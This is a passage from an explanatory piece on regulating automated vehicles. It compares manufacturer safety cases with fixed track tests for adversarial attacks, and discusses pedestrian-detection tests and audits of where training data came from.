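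Supporters of safety cases point out that makers use very different designs. A test written for a camera detector might make little sense for a car with four lidars and a stored map. Attacks also change faster than regulations. If a regulator published one adversarial pattern as a compulsory test, makers could train their models to recognise it, and the cars would pass without being much safer against new patterns.

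Fixed tests can also give false confidence because track time is expensive and regulators can run only a few trials. A car that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row (0.9⁵). To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure. A safety case can include thousands of encounters from simulation and fleet recordings.

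The main argument for fixed tests is that they are easier to trust. A safety case depends on what the maker chooses to examine and on whether the authority is skilled enough to notice gaps, whereas outsiders can repeat a fixed test and use it to compare makers. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, has made a similar complaint about how authorities check that cars obey foreign traffic rules. It considers an audit alone "insufficient" and wants authorities to test cars on the roads concerned. Britain has also found that Regulation 185 has no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

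The older UN regulation on automated lane keeping combines both methods, with fixed tests and a general ban on collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", according to the copy on Lexploria. A similar combination could work for attacks if the authority fixed the result the car must achieve but kept the attack patterns secret. For example, it could require a car to stop at a defaced sign that people can still read, and commission new patterns for each approval.

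Fixed tests are better for measuring gaps in pedestrian detection, such as a failure to detect children, than for measuring resistance to attacks, because attackers can change their methods to defeat a detector. The UN's rule on automatic emergency braking already uses a child-sized dummy, and the rule that NHTSA adopted in 2024 includes a test in which a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars. Regulators could add tests with dummies that represent people using wheelchairs and canes. Because each test has only a small number of runs, they could also ask makers for detection distances from fleet recordings.

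To find out where a maker got its training data, an auditor would have to pick some training clips, ask who recorded and labelled each one, and check whether the maker can answer. Neither a track test nor a fleet's crash record can show this.
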